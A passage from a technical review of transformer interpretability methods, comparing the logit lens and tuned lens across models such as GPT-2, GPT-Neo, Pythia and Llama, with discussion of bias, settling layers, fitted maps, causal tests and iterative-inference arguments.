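The architecture doesn't guarantee that the lens works. nostalgebraist noted that a model could compute the same output while rotating its vectors at every layer, which would make the intermediate readings meaningless. The post gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this.

One proposed reason that intermediate states approximate the final state is the residual connection. A layer that adds little leaves its input nearly unchanged, so states tend to keep the same coordinates unless training favors a switch. The other is weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights and is almost equivalent to a penalty on the sum of their squares. If the penalty for a change is the square of its size, one layer making a change of size 12 incurs a penalty of 144, whereas twelve layers making changes of size 1 incur a total of 12. Training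 should therefore favor many small steps in the same direction.

The argument about residual connections is reasonable, but it only concerns what training is likely to produce. The argument about weight decay is weaker because it relies on an update growing in proportion to a single set of weights, and a feed-forward sub-layer multiplies by two matrices in turn. Doubling both matrices quadruples both the update and the sum of squared weights. The penalty therefore grows in proportion to the update, not its square, so one update of size 12 incurs the same penalty as twelve of size 1. (This is exact for ReLU without offsets, and approximate for GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2.) Weight decay might still encourage gradual change in some other way. One could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without it and comparing their readings.

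If states change a little at a time, as the explanation holds, the early ones should look like the input and the late ones like the output, with a gradual transition in the middle. When nostalgebraist checked this prediction against the plots, GPT-2's readings looked like output almost from the start. In the post, nostalgebraist acknowledges that this is not what the explanation predicts.

### Models on which the lens fails

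Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, even though all three model families have residual connections.

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, even a modified version of the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 when tested on a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. nostalgebraist had already noticed the lens's trouble with GPT-Neo in 2021 and modified it to keep the model's last layer. The modified version feeds h_l into that layer, adds the layer's update, then normalises and unembeds the result. This replaces one of the updates that the original lens sets to zero with a computed one, but it was only partly successful.

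The method failed in another way on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. In GPT-2, by contrast, readings almost never looked like the input. The BLOOM and OPT-125M results are closer to the slow transition from input to output that the 2020 explanation had predicted. So the idea that a transformer immediately turns its input into a prediction and then refines it describes GPT-2, but not transformers in general.

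These failures show that residual connections are not enough to make the logit lens work. Adding weight decay to the explanation probably doesn't fix it, since, as nostalgebraist remarked, transformers are usually trained with weight decay. The original argument was qualified: coordinates stay the same unless there is a reason to switch. That is hard to refute, but it can't be used to predict which models the logit lens will work on.

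If the output layer turns an intermediate state into gibberish, that is weak evidence that the model has not yet computed a sensible prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, states that gave gibberish when read directly with the output layer (the logit lens) gave sensible predictions with the tuned lens, which first applies a map fitted to each layer.

### A bias that can be predicted in advance

A plausible reading can still be systematically off. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the final output gives each vocabulary token over all positions in a large body of text, and did the same for the readings at layer l. If the final output gives "the" an average probability of 4%, unbiased readings should also give it 4% on average. The layer's bias is the KL divergence between the two averaged distributions.

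Zero bias is a much weaker condition than agreement at each position, so an early layer can be unbiased and still predict poorly. For example, a reading that ignored the context and always returned the average frequencies of the final output would have zero bias, but it would be useless for predicting any particular word.

The logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives a typical token, weighted by its probability in the final output, a sixteenth of the average probability that the final output gives it, and at 5 bits a thirty-second. This gap between the lens's average output and the model's own is several hundred times the 0.0068 bits between the averaged final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from one family that differ in size by a factor of 75.

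The lens's bias conflicts with the common description of successive readings as beliefs that the model revises as it takes in more of the context. A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain now, and already expects to raise it to 40% tomorrow, should say 40% today. If the layer 10 reading gives "the" 0.25% on average and the final output gives it 4%, anyone who knows these averages can predict the direction of the revision before seeing the prompt. Belrose and colleagues point out that someone who knew the bias could bet against the lens and make a profit in expectation.

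A rise in the probability of "the" between layer 10 and the end is then ambiguous. Some of it may come from the words of the prompt, but some would have occurred on any prompt, because the later layers always move states towards the form the unembedding decodes.

The published bias figures are for a model on which the logit lens does badly anyway, so they may overstate the problem for other models. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of distortion in Pythia-6.9B, where early logit-lens readings gave frequent tokens far less probability on average than the final output did. The top tokens in these early readings came mostly from outside the thousand most frequent. The tuned lens suggested the opposite starting point. At the first layer, more than 75% of its top tokens were among the ten most frequent, such as "the" and the comma, compared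 with about a third in the final output.

A low bias wouldn't prove a reading right, either. A reading that swapped the probabilities of two equally common words would still have a low bias, because the errors cancel in the average. So the test can disprove, but not prove, that the readings are a sequence of rational beliefs.

### How late predictions settle in recent models

Recent work has replaced the heat maps with a number for each token. Two natural choices are the layer at which the final top token first ranks first and the layer from which it stays there. If a token ranks first at layer 5, loses that rank at layer 9 and regains it for good at layer 28, the first measure gives 5 and the second gives 28.

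Hu used the logit lens to measure the later of these, the settling layer, in six open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20B, and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Each model generated text from nine prompts and always chose the most probable token. More than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, where 33% did. The share was highest in gpt-oss-20B, at 85%. The median token in that model settled 87% of the way up, at about the 21st of 24 layers.

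Nine prompts is a small sample, and the set-up may also have affected the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model without further training after pretraining, repeated itself so much that it used just 45 different tokens in a run of 2,048. It may have settled early partly because such text is easy to continue. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20B also repeated itself heavily and settled latest.

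The criterion is also strict. If two nearly tied tokens swap places at the second-to-last layer, the top token counts as settling at the very end, even though the distribution may have been almost final for some time. A reading can also be confident before it settles. Hu found that the readings became concentrated on a few tokens around the middle of the network, before the final top token was fixed.

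Predictions settle earlier when there is less to decide. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four models multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to rank only the four answer letters. For each model they looked for the layer at which the average rank of the eventual answer improved most. These are their results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, with 100 questions per model:

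| Model | Layer of largest improvement | Average rank of eventual answer, layer before → at that layer | Mean accuracy from that layer on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18 of 32 | 2.54 → 1.52 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20 of 32 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct | 32 of 40 | 2.45 → 1.73 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

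In a single layer, Qwen's eventual answer moves from an average rank near 2.5, the level expected if the four options were in random order, to almost always first. From that layer on, the model's accuracy equals its final accuracy, so "decision" is a fair word for this model and task. The word fits the other models less well. Llama's eventual answer still had an average rank of 1.52 at layer 18, and 1.97 on the harder MMLU-Pro questions, so on many questions it did not yet rank first. Every model has a layer of largest improvement by definition, so finding one doesn't show that the answer is settled there.

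That layer was nevertheless stable. It was the same across all four question sets in Qwen and Mistral, and in Llama and Granite it changed only on the hardest set, to layers 23 and 33 respectively. Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on similar questions did not change it, except that Llama's layer for the hardest set returned to 18. These figures don't cover the rest of the vocabulary, however. The letter "B" can score higher than "A", "C" and "D" while thousands of other tokens score higher than all four.

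The layer at which the model's final prediction first becomes the top-ranked token also depends on the kind of word. Gupta and colleagues measured this layer with the tuned lens. In both Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, it averaged around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In Llama-3-8B, it was about layer 20 for one-word answers to factual questions and about layer 25 for the first token of longer answers. The pattern was similar for the layer at which the final prediction took the top rank for the last time.

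A common token such as "the" may first take the lead before the model has processed the context that makes it the right prediction. If most early readings favour a few very common tokens, one of them will often match the final prediction by chance. About 80% of first-layer guesses that were among the ten most frequent tokens had changed by the final layer.

Models can also differ under the same test. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often the final top token was among a layer's top three in two models that take spoken questions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed towards 100% from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19, then rose sharply at layer 21. A reading from layer 15 would therefore give some indication of Qwen2.5-Omni's output but none of Kimi-Audio's.

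The layout of the prompt can change the result even within one model. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) varied the position of the document containing the answer among other documents. The gap between the layer where the correct token first ranked highest and the layer where it became final was widest when that document was in the middle. The study is small, but it suggests that an early top ranking is least reliable on the prompts that models handle worst.

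The order in which examples appear to settle, from shallow layers to deep ones, can depend on the lens. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the examples Pythia 12B learned later in training were also the ones whose predictions settled at later layers. On QQP, a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. Examples learned later therefore tended to settle at later layers when measured with the tuned lens, but at earlier layers when measured with the logit lens.

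The late settling in Hu's measurements limits how much computation stopping early could save. In the five models other than gpt-oss-20B, the layers above the average settling point held between 7% and 24% of the parameters. That is the most an ideal rule could skip on average, and the rule would have to identify a settled token without running the later layers, which might still change it.

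## Checking whether layers share coordinates, and fitting a map when they do not

When the logit lens fails, the state may lack the prediction, or it may hold the prediction in different coordinates, as in network two. Researchers try to separate these cases by fitting a map from the early layer to a later one. If the mapped state gives good predictions where the unchanged state gives poor ones, the early state contained useful information in a different form. However, a fitted map can also perform some of the later layers' computation.

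### Unchanged states compared with a regression

Yom Din and colleagues ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a GPT-2 with 48 layers and a BERT with 24. They picked a random position in each sentence and recorded the state h_l there after each layer l. In BERT, they first masked the word at that position. For each pair of layers l and m, they found the matrix A that minimises the total squared distance between A·h_l and h_m. They then used 3,000 other sentences to compare A·h_l with the unchanged h_l as substitutes for h_m.

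They scored the fit of each substitute with r², averaged over the coordinates. For each coordinate, r² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the coordinate's variance. A perfect substitute scores 1, one that always gives the coordinate's average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The mapped states scored higher than the unchanged ones throughout both networks. In BERT, the unchanged state failed completely as a substitute between most pairs of layers.

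A poor r² when the intermediate state is used unchanged in place of the final state is evidence that the two aren't close, but it doesn't show that directions have changed their meaning. If a coordinate has a variance of 1 and the later layers add exactly 5 to it on every prompt, the squared error is 25 and r² is −24, even though adding 5 to the intermediate value would match the final value exactly.

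Up to layer 44 of GPT-2, mapping the state raised how often its top token matched the model's by more than 20 percentage points. In early layers, the mapped state's top token matched the model's 28% to 45% of the time and was among the model's top ten 62% to 82% of the time. In the first ten layers of BERT, the unchanged state's top token was almost never among the model's top ten. The mapped state's top token matched 8% to 52% of the time, depending on the layer and on how many of the model's top tokens counted as a match.

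One test sentence began "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" and ended with a masked word. Halfway through BERT, the unchanged state gave "cyclist" and "emergencies", while the state mapped by the matrix gave "2009" and "2008". BERT's final answer was "september", so the mapped state gave the same kind of word, a date, but not the same date.

BERT is a post-norm model, so its final state isn't a plain sum of an earlier state and later updates, and a poor result for unchanged states is less surprising than in GPT-2. GPT-2 is therefore the fairer test of the approximation view. BERT's advantage for this experiment is that the input at the tested position is always the same mask token, so any information about the missing word in the state there must have come from other positions through attention. In GPT-2, the current word is often a good guide to the next one, and a matrix can learn such pairs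 by itself.

The maps also worked on a different kind of text from the one they were fitted on. Yom Din and colleagues repeated the fit on news sentences, then tested the maps from each source on the other. Swapping the maps lowered GPT-2's precision by 5.5% in one direction and 8% in the other, and changed BERT's by about 1% at most.

They also tested which parts of a layer a matrix can replace in a 24-layer GPT-2. Replacing only the attention sub-layers after layer l with matrices that act on each position separately, while leaving the feed-forward sub-layers running, did less damage than replacing the feed-forward sub-layers or the normalisation. From about layer 7 on, it also gave better predictions than replacing all the layers after l with a single matrix. Part of what the single matrix misses is therefore nonlinear processing at the same position, which doesn't depend on new information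 from elsewhere in the text.

Seshadri (2024), in *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions*, repeated the design on GPT-2 XL, Phi-3 Mini and Llama 2 7B with a much more restricted map. The map normalises each coordinate, compresses the state to about 1% of its width (30 numbers instead of 3,072 in Phi-3 Mini), and expands it again. In all three models, it predicted the output better than the unchanged state up to at least half the depth, so in those layers the mismatch in coordinates did more harm than the compression. In the last layers the unchanged state did better, presumably because its coordinates were already close to the final ones and the compression lost detail.

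### How the tuned lens works

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens at about the same time. It changes the logit lens in two steps.

The first step is to add a learned offset b_l to the state, which can stand in for the average of the remaining updates:

q_l = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h_l + b_l))

An offset is the same for every prompt, so it can't undo a swap of coordinates. The second step therefore multiplies the state by a learned matrix A_l:

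q_l = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(A_l h_l + b_l))

For network two, the correct matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the offset is zero. Each layer has its own matrix and offset, which stay the same for all prompts and positions.

Training adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. The model's weights stay fixed. Every matrix starts as the identity and every offset as zero, so before training the tuned lens is the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. Where possible, they used text from the model developers' validation set. Training a full set of lenses took under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

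The method fits a map for each layer and keeps the model's own unembedding, rather than learning a new one each time. For the largest GPT-2, the map's matrix has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million, whereas a new unembedding would have about 80 million. New unembeddings also needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

Yom Din and colleagues' regression uses an importantly different loss, the squared distance between vectors. Coordinates with a large variance dominate that distance, even if they hardly affect the next token. The KL loss depends only on the predictions, so the mapped state need not lie near h_L.

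### Drift and outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B

The case for fitting a matrix depends on representational drift, a change from layer to layer in the directions that encode the same information. Belrose and colleagues looked for drift in Pythia 12B by computing a covariance matrix for the states at each layer, which records how much each coordinate varies over many tokens and how each pair of coordinates varies together. To compare two layers, they treated each covariance matrix as a list of numbers and took the cosine similarity of the two lists.

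Two coordinates dominated the result because their variance was so large that they made up most of the covariance from layer 4 onward. With these coordinates removed, the similarity between layers fell smoothly with distance. The last layer's covariance often differed sharply from that of the layers just before it. This is a particular problem for the logit lens, which decodes every state as if it came from the last layer.

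Outliers can distort a reading even when the other coordinates keep their meaning. One very large coordinate makes the final normalisation shrink the others, as the third coordinate did in the two-token model. If the model removes the outlier before the end, an early reading will understate the other coordinates.

Covariance is only indirect evidence about coordinates. In network two, if the scores of A and B vary equally, swapping them leaves the covariance unchanged. Conversely, a layer that adds new information changes the covariance even if the old information stays in place.

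Applying one layer's map to another layer is a more direct test. Belrose and colleagues measured how much the prediction loss rises when a lens trained on one layer is applied to another. This transfer penalty was low between nearby layers of Pythia 12B. Across pairs of layers, its rank correlation with covariance similarity was −0.78, so maps tended to transfer better between layers with similar covariance. Maps transferred worse from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

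The logit lens is one such transfer. It takes the identity map, which is correct at the last layer, and applies it to every other layer. It can fail even when the penalties between neighbouring layers are low, because small changes of coordinates can add up over many layers.

Fine-tuning a model changed its coordinates little. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On conversations, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna. On general text, its divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the lens trained on Vicuna.

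### How much fitting improves the reading

Belrose and colleagues scored the lenses by perplexity, which measures how well a prediction fits the actual next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 equals the average uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between models. It also did better on BLOOM 560M, whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer.

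The tuned lens also had a much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B. This is weaker evidence in its favor than its perplexity, because training the lens largely ensures low bias. If the lens gave "the" too little probability on average, changing the offset to make "the" more probable would lower the loss.

*Darkness Visible* gives accuracies for both lenses in its 12-layer model. The last column below is the share of the logit lens's shortfall from the final 39.0% that the tuned lens makes up:

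| State after | Logit lens: correct next token on top | Tuned lens | Share of shortfall made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 17% |
| Layer 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 25% |
| Layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 43% |
| Layer 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 63% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% | – |

Halfway through the model, fitting a map nearly doubles the accuracy, but three quarters of the shortfall remains. Either the state at that position still lacks the information, or the information is in a form that a matrix and an offset can't decode. Mismatched coordinates therefore explain only part of the logit lens's poor early readings in this model. Near the end, where the shortfall is small, they explain most of it.

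### What a successful map shows

A good tuned-lens reading shows that the prediction can be recovered from h_l, but not that h_l is close to h_L or that the model's output layer could use h_l. Network two would pass a tuned-lens test perfectly, even though neither is true of it.

The documentation for *Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's software library for the method, describes the output as "the best prediction that can be made" from a layer's states. This is true only among predictions made with a matrix and an offset, and only to the extent that training finds the best matrix and offset. A more flexible map might recover more. The output also shows what can be predicted from the state, which may differ from what the model has computed by that layer.

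The map must also be the same for every prompt, as a result in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) illustrates. Golden held the nonlinear parts of models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 at the values they take on one input. Matrices applied to the token embeddings then reproduced the final output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. But these matrices differ for every input sequence, and computing them requires running the whole model, so they do not show that the embeddings already contained the answer in a fixed form.

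### Cues that the model has not yet used

The main objection to fitted maps is that they can learn to predict the answer from cues that the model hasn't yet turned into a prediction. Suppose a prompt contains a film review with the word "superb" and ends with "This review is". At layer 8, the state at the last position records that "superb" occurred, and at layer 20 the model uses this to raise the score of "positive". If states that record "superb" often precede an output of "positive" in the training text, a fitted matrix can learn to map the direction for "superb" to the direction for "positive". The tuned lens then shows "positive" at layer 8, twelve layers before the model computes it.

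*Understanding AI from the Inside* makes a similar criticism, that a map trained to match the final output may hide the intermediate steps. The survey cites evidence that the tuned lens skips these steps more than the logit lens does. The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages how small changes to the state affect later final states, without training on the output.

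The embedding row in the table above gives an idea of how much a map can do alone. No layer has acted at that point, yet fitting a map raises the accuracy from 0.7% to 3.5%. The map may need almost no information from the state to reach that score. Gupta and colleagues put "the" at 4% to 5% of tokens, so a map that always guessed "the" could score about as well on ordinary English text.

This affects Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that models begin with statistical guesses, because the early tuned-lens readings were mostly very common tokens. When a state contains little information about the output, the reading with the lowest average loss is close to the average output distribution, in which a common token ranks first. The lens would therefore show "the" in an early layer even if nothing in the state corresponded to a guess.

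Gupta and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the lens itself makes common tokens dominate the early readings. They pointted out that these tokens dominate only the early readings, although the lenses for all layers are trained with the same loss. But later states contain more information, so their lenses can rely less on the average. They also found that the lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final output does, but training encourages this anyway.

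In their third and stronger test, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction. That is hard to explain as a direct result of rewarding the lens for "the". However, the test changed the weight of only one token, and a map that promotes other common words may also promote "the".

There may be no sharp line between translating a prediction and computing it. If layer 20 turns "superb" into "positive" with something close to a matrix multiplication, the lens is doing the same operation earlier. The distinction matters for finding out when the model reached its answer, but not for saving computing time, since an accurate early prediction is useful wherever it comes from.

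### The target and the controls

Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses to match the model's final distribution instead of the actual next token. This is the right target for testing whether h_l approximates h_L, because training on the actual next token would encourage a lens to correct the model's errors. For example, if a model wrongly completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", training on correct text would push the lens toward "Canberra", even though the model's final state produces "Sydney".

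A lens fitted from layer l to the last layer can learn relations that the model only computes after layer l, because its target includes everything the model has computed by the last layer. Decoding something from layer l with this lens therefore doesn't establish that the model had already computed it there. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) overstates the case when it says that such a lens cannot learn information beyond what the model has already computed.

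That paper's experiment shows that such a lens can depart from its target, the model's final output. The models read sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits symbols, for which the correct next-symbol probabilities are known. At early to middle layers, the lens's readings were closer to these probabilities than the model's final output was. The paper concludes that the model had a nearly optimal prediction partway through and that later layers moved it slightly away, perhaps because of tendencies learned in pretraining. Alternatively, the readings may be more accurate partly because a simple map can't copy all of the output's errors and so produces a smoothed version of the output.

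Several controls help to judge a fitted map:

- A constant prediction, equal to the average final distribution, shows how well a lens can do without using the state.
- A map fitted to the embeddings shows what the current token and its position can predict.
- An offset without a matrix can't turn one direction into another, so any prompt-specific prediction it reveals was already in coordinates that the output layer decodes. The further gain from adding a matrix is the part that could be either translation or computation.
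- Text from a different source shows whether the map has learned associations peculiar to its training text, as in Yom Din and colleagues' exchange of Wikipedia and news.

A map can also overfit if it is fitted on too few examples. With 9,000 sentences, Yom Din and colleagues had nearly six examples for each of the 1,600 input coordinates in GPT-2. Seshadri used the same number of sentences for Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 coordinates, so a full matrix was fitted with only about two examples per coordinate. Testing on separate sentences prevents overfitting from inflating the score, but a poor score may then mean only that the fit needed more data.

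### Causal tests of the tuned lens

A lens might also rely on features that the model doesn't use to produce its output. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which searches for the direction in the residual stream whose removal most changes the lens's output, measured by average KL divergence. The method removes a direction by replacing the state's component along it with that component's average over a dataset. It then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found.

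They then removed the same directions from the model's states, let the remaining layers run, and measured the change in the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but not the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens overall, and removing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

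This is good evidence that the lens doesn't depend on features irrelevant to the model, but it doesn't answer the objection about unused cues. In the film-review example, removing the record of "superb" at layer 8 would change both the lens's reading and the output, because layer 20 uses that record. The correlation would be high even though the model had not yet formed its prediction by layer 8. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it optimises one direction at a time.

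In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether an intervention changes the lens and the model in the same way. They took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the state's components along them with those from a different, randomly chosen text. They then compared the resulting change in the lens's distribution (the stimulus) with the change in the model's final distribution (the response). Their measure was a cosine similarity between the changes in log-probability, with more weight on likely tokens. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, this similarity is 1 if both distributions shift towards the same token and −1 if they shift towards different ones.

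Stimulus-response alignment was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. For both, it was higher at later layers, so changes in an early reading are a less reliable guide to what the model will do. Even perfect alignment would not show when the model reaches its prediction, because replacing "superb" with "dreadful" moves both the intermediate and final distributions from "positive" to "negative".

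Gupta and colleagues ran a narrower causal check. They took a state from a run on a sentiment question, where the options are "positive" and "negative", and put it into a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a late one. They compared the layer where this changed with the layer where the tuned lens first ranked only valid options at the top.

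The two agreed well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B, where the lens placed the change too late. In that model, the top tokens in the middle layers included "neutral", which wasn't an option, and sometimes a lower-case version of a letter. These tokens seem to have been the right type of answer, and the strict definition of a valid option caused at least part of the disagreement. The test also shows only when the model has fixed the set of options, not when it has chosen one.

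### Results on newer models and other uses

The tuned lens is easy to reproduce. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that newly trained lenses for Pythia had layer-by-layer scores that correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with those of the published lenses. Lenses for other models helped unevenly. On questions about geography, fitting a lens raised the score from 0.002 to 0.576 at layer 27 of a Qwen model and from 0.260 to 0.698 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. Fitting a lens did not correct the unusual result at Gemma's final layer.

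The same paper used both lenses to choose the layer at which to steer Gemma-2-2B by adding a vector that pushes the output towards a chosen answer. Choosing with the logit lens gave the best layer, or nearly the best, for four of five types of task, while the tuned lens did so for only one. For analogies, the logit lens led to layer 24, the best layer, and the tuned lens led to layer 21, where steering was only 8% as effective. The model does not apply the tuned lens's fitted matrix to the added vector, so the logit lens measures something closer to what matters for steering. So a better estimate of the final prediction is not always a better guide to where an intervention will work.

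*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) used the tuned lens to trace how a model completes a sentence about the best of times with "worst". The relevant parts of the model were readable from layer 3 with the tuned lens, but only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens. With the tuned lens, a feed-forward unit at layer 5 decoded to "opposite". The early layers may promote "worst" in coordinates that the logit lens misses, or the fitted map may connect "best" with "worst" before the model does. The earlier reading alone doesn't distinguish these two explanations.

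A failed fit can also mislead. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its states, and tests whether they contain the answer in a rotated form. At best, fitting raised the share of decoded tokens related to the correct output from 0.034 to 0.053. The paper presents this as a strong negative result because its map was diagonal and could only stretch or shrink each coordinate. But a diagonal map can't undo a rotation, or even the swap in network two, so its failure is weaker evidence against a rotated answer than the failure of a full matrix would be.

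The tuned lens also did poorly on image inputs in *LatentLens* (2026), which tested language models that receive vectors representing parts of an image. With Llama 3 8B and the SigLIP image encoder, 8.9% of the tuned lens's readings were interpretable, compared with 7.1% for the logit lens and 62.3% for the paper's own method. On the other three combinations of model and encoder, the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens, and in one of them it scored 31 to 44 percentage points lower at layers 24 to 31. A likely reason is that the tuned lens is trained to match the next-token distribution, which need not describe the image at an image position.

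A lens trained to match the model's output can still produce readings that contain other information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses on three models that answer questions about images, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contained a blue sphere. Using the lens's scores for the top two answer tokens at every layer, simple classifiers could recover much of the information about properties not mentioned in the question, such as the object's size and material. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that decoding a property shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

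## Checking whether each layer improves on the last

A fitted map shows how much of the final prediction can be recovered from a single layer, so checking for steady improvement requires comparing each layer with the next. Wang and colleagues proved only that networks exist in which the error never grows. Two papers on image networks argued that ordinary training produces something similar, and researchers later applied the argument to transformers.

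### Refining one set of features

Residual networks still work after almost any single layer is removed. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, pointed out that this fits badly with how most researchers then thought of deep networks, as computing a more abstract description of the input at every layer, from edges to shapes to objects. If each layer built a new description from the previous one, removing a layer would leave the next with an input it couldn't use.

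"Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation" proposes that residual blocks work in groups called stages, each a run of blocks with the same width. The first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the others refine it. In this view, a new level of abstraction begins only where the width changes.

To make this precise, let a_k be the value of one feature after block k of a stage, and let t be the value it is converging to. Greff and colleagues require that, averaged over inputs,

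E[a_k − t] = 0

The estimate may be far off for a single image, but the errors average to zero. The same is true after the previous block, so the average update must also be zero.

They tested the condition on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 ImageNet validation images. In the first three stages the average error was close to zero, and its standard deviation shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, which has only three blocks, the estimates were too low on average.

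Refinement would make the error shrink from layer to layer, but so would unrelated updates. Suppose every block adds an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is the difference between the current value and the value after the last block. The error always has mean 0, but its standard deviation falls from 2 with four blocks to go to 1 with one block to go. It shrinks only because fewer random numbers remain to be added.

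A zero average doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning, either. Network two, the earlier example in which the last layer swaps the scores of tokens A and B, could pass this test. If the two tokens have the same average score over all prompts, the swap changes each coordinate by zero on average.

A transformer has the same width throughout, so by this definition its whole stack would be a single stage. That is a much stronger claim than Greff and colleagues made about ResNets.

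### Why training might reward updates that lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, based their argument on the loss. Write ℒ(h) for the loss that results from applying the output layer directly to a state h and comparing the prediction with the correct answer. If the update is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

ℒ(h_l + F_l(h_l)) ≈ ℒ(h_l) + F_l(h_l) · g_l

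Here g_l is the gradient of ℒ at h_l, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Repeating the step up to the last layer gives

ℒ(h_L) ≈ ℒ(h_l) + F_l(h_l) · g_l + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1)) · g_(L−1)

Training minimises the left-hand side. An update that points against the gradient makes its dot product on the right negative, so training should favour such updates. Each layer would then resemble a step of the gradient descent that trains the weights, except that it would change the state instead.

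The argument isn't specific to images, and it gives a reason for the updates to point in a useful direction, which the sum of updates alone does not. However, training rewards only the total, so one layer can raise the loss if another lowers it by more. Suppose A is the correct token in the two-token example. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of A's probability, falls from 0.31 to 0.20 to 0.13 nats in network one, but rises from 1.31 to 1.70 before falling to 0.13 in network two.

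The approximation is also accurate only for small updates. Network two's last update has a length of 2.5, nearly as long as the state it is added to (2.7). The first-order formula predicts that this update lowers the loss by 2.86 nats, which would make the loss negative, but the actual fall is 1.57. For network one's last update, the formula predicts a fall of 0.09 and the actual fall is 0.07. A large update can raise the loss even when it points against the gradient. On the curve x², for example, a step of −3 from x = 1 points downhill but ends at x = −2, where the value is 4 instead of 1.

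Even when every update lowers the loss, the states need not approach h_L. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a layer that moves the state from (2, 1) to (6.5, 5) lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.20 while increasing the distance from the final state (3, 1) from 1 to 5.3. If the model's final prediction is wrong, the loss can also rise as the reading approaches that prediction. The argument therefore supports, at most, steady improvement in the readings on examples that the model gets right.

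The result also depends on which gradient is used. The derivation uses the gradient of the loss from reading h_l directly. Training normally computes the gradient through all the remaining layers, and this can point the opposite way. For example, network two adds 0.5 to the second coordinate between its two intermediate states. When the state is read directly, this update favours B and raises the loss, so its cosine with the direct gradient is 0.71. But the last layer swaps the coordinates, so the update ends up favouring A, and its cosine with the gradient through the remaining layers is −0.71. A researcher who used the second gradient would find an improvement that the logit lens does not show.

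### Early blocks build features and later blocks refine them

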